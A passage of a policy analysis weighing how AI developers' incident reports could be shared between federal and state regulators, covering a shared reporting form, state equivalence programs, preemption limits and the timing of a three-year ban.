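A shared form would remove most of the duplicate paperwork without displacing any state law. Cedar would complete it by 9:00 a.m. on March 4, and a federal website would send copies to each state that required a report. The form would have to include every fact that any participating state requires, and each state would have to accept it as satisfying its own law. States could build such a system without Congress. In 2008, state financial regulators launched a common online system for licensing mortgage companies, while each state kept its own licensing rules. States could still disagree about what counts as an incident, though, and each additional office that holds a report increases the risk of a leak. The states would need common confidentiality rules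 before accepting any reports.

Another possibility is to have developers report only to Commerce and give state attorneys general access to the reports, as the July FRONTIER Act would for those who opt in. This suits a state that wants information but has no office to collect it. But states would see only what federal law makes reportable. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, attorneys general would stop receiving reports about the models that fell below it.

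Congress could instead let an equivalent state rule stand in for the federal one. Under workplace safety law, a state can run its own program if it is at least as effective as the federal one, and more than 20 states do so for private employers. For AI incidents, Cedar would report to California, which would forward the report to Commerce. California would probably have to shorten its 15-day deadline to qualify. The hard part is deciding who judges equivalence. If the Secretary of Commerce decides, an administration that opposes state AI laws could reject all of them. Congress could limit that discretion by listing the tests in the statute, such as a deadline no later than the federal one and a definition that covers at least the same events. Broadband Breakfast raises the same issue about Trahan's revision, under which someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective".

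Bullock suggests instead that displacing state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting would be a "very reasonable compromise" if robust federal rules on the same subjects replaced them. Developers would then follow one set of rules on these subjects, and states could still regulate chatbots or discrimination. But California couldn't fix a gap in the federal definition of an incident, so the compromise would be safer with an end date.

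The three-year limit in the June draft had that advantage, although Congress could keep extending it, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes. The starting date matters as much as the length. Suppose a three-year ban took effect on March 1, 2027, but Commerce wasn't ready to receive reports until September 1, 2028. Developers might have no one to report to for the first 18 months, and Congress would have only the remaining 18 to see whether the federal system worked. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, asked the FRONTIER Act's sponsors not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this by starting the three years on the day Commerce opens its reporting system. State reporting duties would continue until then, so a delay at Commerce wouldn't leave a gap in reporting.
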